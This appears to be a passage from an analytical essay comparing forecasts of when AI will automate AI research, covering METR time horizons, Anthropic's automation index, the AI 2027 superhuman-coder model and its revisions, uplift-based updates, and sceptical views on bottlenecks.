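Slower growth also makes the choice of threshold more important. Waiting for a working year instead of a working month adds 15 months to the forecast if the horizon doubles every 131 days, but 25 months if it doubles every seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add another 10 months at the faster rate or 16 at the slower one, assuming the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for the model's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that range puts a horizon of one working month anywhere from November 2026 to October 2027.

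Extrapolating Anthropic's automation index produces another set of dates. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, or five points a month. A straight line through those two figures reaches 90% around September 2027 and 100% around November. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off near 100%, passes 90% around January 2027 when fitted to the same figures.

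The months in between fit the straight line better. The logistic curve gives only 4% for May, when the index was at 12%. Fitting the logistic curve to May and August instead moves its 90% date from January to June, so the forecast differs by five months depending on whether one trusts the 1% figure. The November index should make the choice easier, because the straight line predicts 41% and the original logistic curve predicts 75%.

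The share of work that AI does autonomously has stayed at zero, so it has no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could instead estimate its growth from the other levels. If the categories of work follow a bell curve and the levels are evenly spaced, the autonomous share should reach 26% when the share that AI leads reaches 90%. But anyone who thinks the last step is unusually hard would reject the assumption of even spacing, so this estimate wouldn't persuade them.

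### Guesses about thresholds

Past forecasts suggest that choosing the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can do) at which research would speed up can be a bigger problem than extrapolating the trend. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* assumed that the horizon doubles every 170 days and calculated that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. It suggested that AI R&D might start speeding up substantially at about that point. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, extended a faster trend, with a doubling every 3.5 months. This would give models a horizon of about six months in early 2028, which the essay guessed would be enough to double the pace of R&D inside AI companies.

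METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled by October 2026, when the best models had a horizon of about one working week. The essay's threshold, six months of work, is about 25 times as long. If AI caused most of the acceleration, as METR thinks, that threshold is more than four doublings too high, but it could still be right if reinforcement learning or extra chips caused the acceleration.

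Forecasters can also set a threshold for the pace of progress itself. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might soon meet this definition. Cotra thinks, based on METR's evidence, that it already has. A forecaster who uses pace could therefore conclude that the threshold has been crossed, while one who uses month-long tasks would still expect that to happen in 2027.

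### How *AI 2027* dated a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a company will develop a "superhuman coder". To meet the definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing them.

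Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler method started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon required was a month and a half of human work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

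The table extrapolates from the same starting point in both ways. It leaves out their other adjustments, such as the time agents need to become fast and cheap enough, and any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

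The two thresholds are more than two years apart if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months apart if each doubling is faster than the last. The accelerating curve would reach any horizon within 45 months, because its doubling times add up to no more than that. It would reach a horizon of a million years by December 2028.

In the full simulation, this method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. Their overall medians were later, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, because they allowed for factors outside the model. The scenario's authors originally chose 2027 because it was one author's median date for artificial general intelligence. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the author's most likely single year.

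A second method included some of what the time horizon misses. It predicted when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then added time for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Estimates by professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to 75 months, although they allowed less time than Lifland did for growth in the time horizon itself. Much of the difference came from working without feedback, for which they allowed 18 months and Lifland allowed 6.

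### Objections to the curve and the tasks

Critics argued that the early dates came from the superexponential curve, which had little support from data. Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen it partly because the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, and partly because METR's doubling time had already shortened from 7 months to 3.5, though on few data points. The authors conceded some mistakes to one critic and paid a $500 bounty, but replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. After feedback, Lifland revised both models in May 2025, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030.

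Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a bug in the forecast's code as well. It was supposed to interpolate only the extra speed that AI adds, but it interpolated the total speed. In their example, the speed of AI R&D halfway to a superhuman coder should have been multiplied by 1.87, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence.

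Naam objects to the tasks used to measure horizons. The 80% horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those Naam calculates for real work at OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those for Google. For OpenAI, the gap between benchmark tasks and real work accounts for a factor of 33, and the remaining factor of 3.4 arises because the scenario's curve is above the benchmark trend.

The forecast did allow for the first of these problems. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough if the tasks were like real work and the best people set the times, but he required ten years on METR's tasks, a 20-fold allowance. Using Naam's factor of 33 instead would add less than one doubling, or about three months at the assumed pace. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap keeps growing, in which case no fixed allowance would be enough, but this rests on only four months of data.

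### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) judged that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, which would move the scenario's takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The results also varied by category. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of what the scenario had predicted, but uplift was at only 17%.

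AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time to four months and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Lowering the threshold removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the forecast without any change in what models could do.

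In August the group started to rely mainly on uplift. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that perhaps no finite one does. Their simple alternative extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra output that AI provides. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was currently 2, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that the threshold was an uplift of 20. The extra output therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

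The uplift threshold is much less uncertain than the required horizon. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. By contrast, Lifland's interval for the required horizon in the 2025 forecast spanned almost 14 doublings, or about five years.

The starting point, however, is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly a lower bound on current uplift, based on METR's second trial, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With the other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Changing the unit has therefore replaced an argument about how good AI must become with one about how useful it is now. That is an improvement, because better trials and records could settle the second.

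The August update also used a third measure, the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizon, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date. This agreement is less impressive because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured their existing views.

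### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts far more than any of this. On 10 November, all six forecasters in the new update predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues define this as happening when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

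They published a date for each quantity they extrapolated:

| Quantity or method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, on a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Levels in Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
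| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The five dates span less than a year and a half, but they aren't independent evidence. Several depend on METR's report, whose most important evidence is redacted, and others on statements about Anthropic from its own staff or models. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other forecasters who reconsidered their dates in the same weeks because of METR's report. If METR's estimate is wrong, most of these forecasts are wrong too.

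The earliest date has another weakness. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. The authors kept only the runs in which it did. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those runs may be right about November by accident. The authors looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusions.

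Those runs also typically assume that by September AI was as good as a median researcher at choosing what to try, a skill called research taste. In its August update, the group mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents settled on weak methods within hours and did not abandon them. A forecaster who gives more weight to whole projects should therefore doubt the February date, even while accepting METR's estimate of the pace.

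The date from the automation index needs an extra assumption too, because a person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads.

### A jump or a trend

Much of Anthropic's acceleration may instead have happened only once. The alternative from dprkay has a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

How much this matters depends on how fast the index grows from here. Suppose full automation required 30 more points on Anthropic's index. At the current rate of 29 points a year, that would take just over a year. If METR's factor of 1.9 is right, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. At 1.63 times that earlier rate, the 30 points would take between 14 and 15 months. If the whole increase came from a one-time jump and growth returned to the earlier rate, they would take about two years.

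The difference is larger for forecasts in which the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues tested their model with AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If the factor keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7 in November 2027. If the part above 1 instead keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the factor will be almost 10. The year to November 2027 would then bring about four years of progress at the old pace, compared with just over two in the first case. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds.

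nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic got a late boost from training reasoning models, predicts no compounding. After OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, it stayed at a roughly steady rate. Another year of Anthropic's results should show whether the same happens there.

### Why some expect it to take much longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In a November discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These probabilities are a better comparison than 2040 and 2027, because full automation normally means all work, including physical work, not just AI research.

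Erdil doesn't seem to think that current measurements greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, until ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely.

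Erdil's forecast rests on how much progress additional research produces when computing power and data do not grow with it. A longer time horizon or a higher share of tasks would provide little evidence about this. Even if Anthropic's index reached 100% in 2027, Erdil could still expect progress to slow afterwards.

### Telling the disagreements apart

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI R&D, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The feedback loop has three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before, but has changed position only slightly on the second, where computing power could be a bottleneck.

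Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. That speed-up is still consistent with quite severe bottlenecks. If labour accounts for 55% of the work, an uplift of 4 gives a pace of 1.7 under Amdahl's law, the figure Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report, and 2.1 under Greenblatt's formula. METR's data don't show which formula is right. At an uplift of 20, the threshold for an automated coder in August, the pace is still only 2.1 under Amdahl's law but 5.2 under Greenblatt's formula.

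Two forecasters could therefore agree on the unit, today's uplift and the date of automated coding, and still disagree completely about the years that follow. The dispute between Naam and the AI Futures Project is more about units, since they disagree about whether success on benchmark tasks or on researchers' own requests better predicts automation.

Asking two forecasters for two dates can show which kind of disagreement they have. The first is when a company would rather keep its AI than its researchers. The second is when AI would surpass the best experts in every field, assuming the first had already happened and the company could buy no more chips. If only their first dates differ, tracking the same projects in both units could help them agree. If their second dates differ, they need evidence on how much faster a company progresses when its researchers get more done with the same computing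 power, which improving the time horizon measure will not provide.
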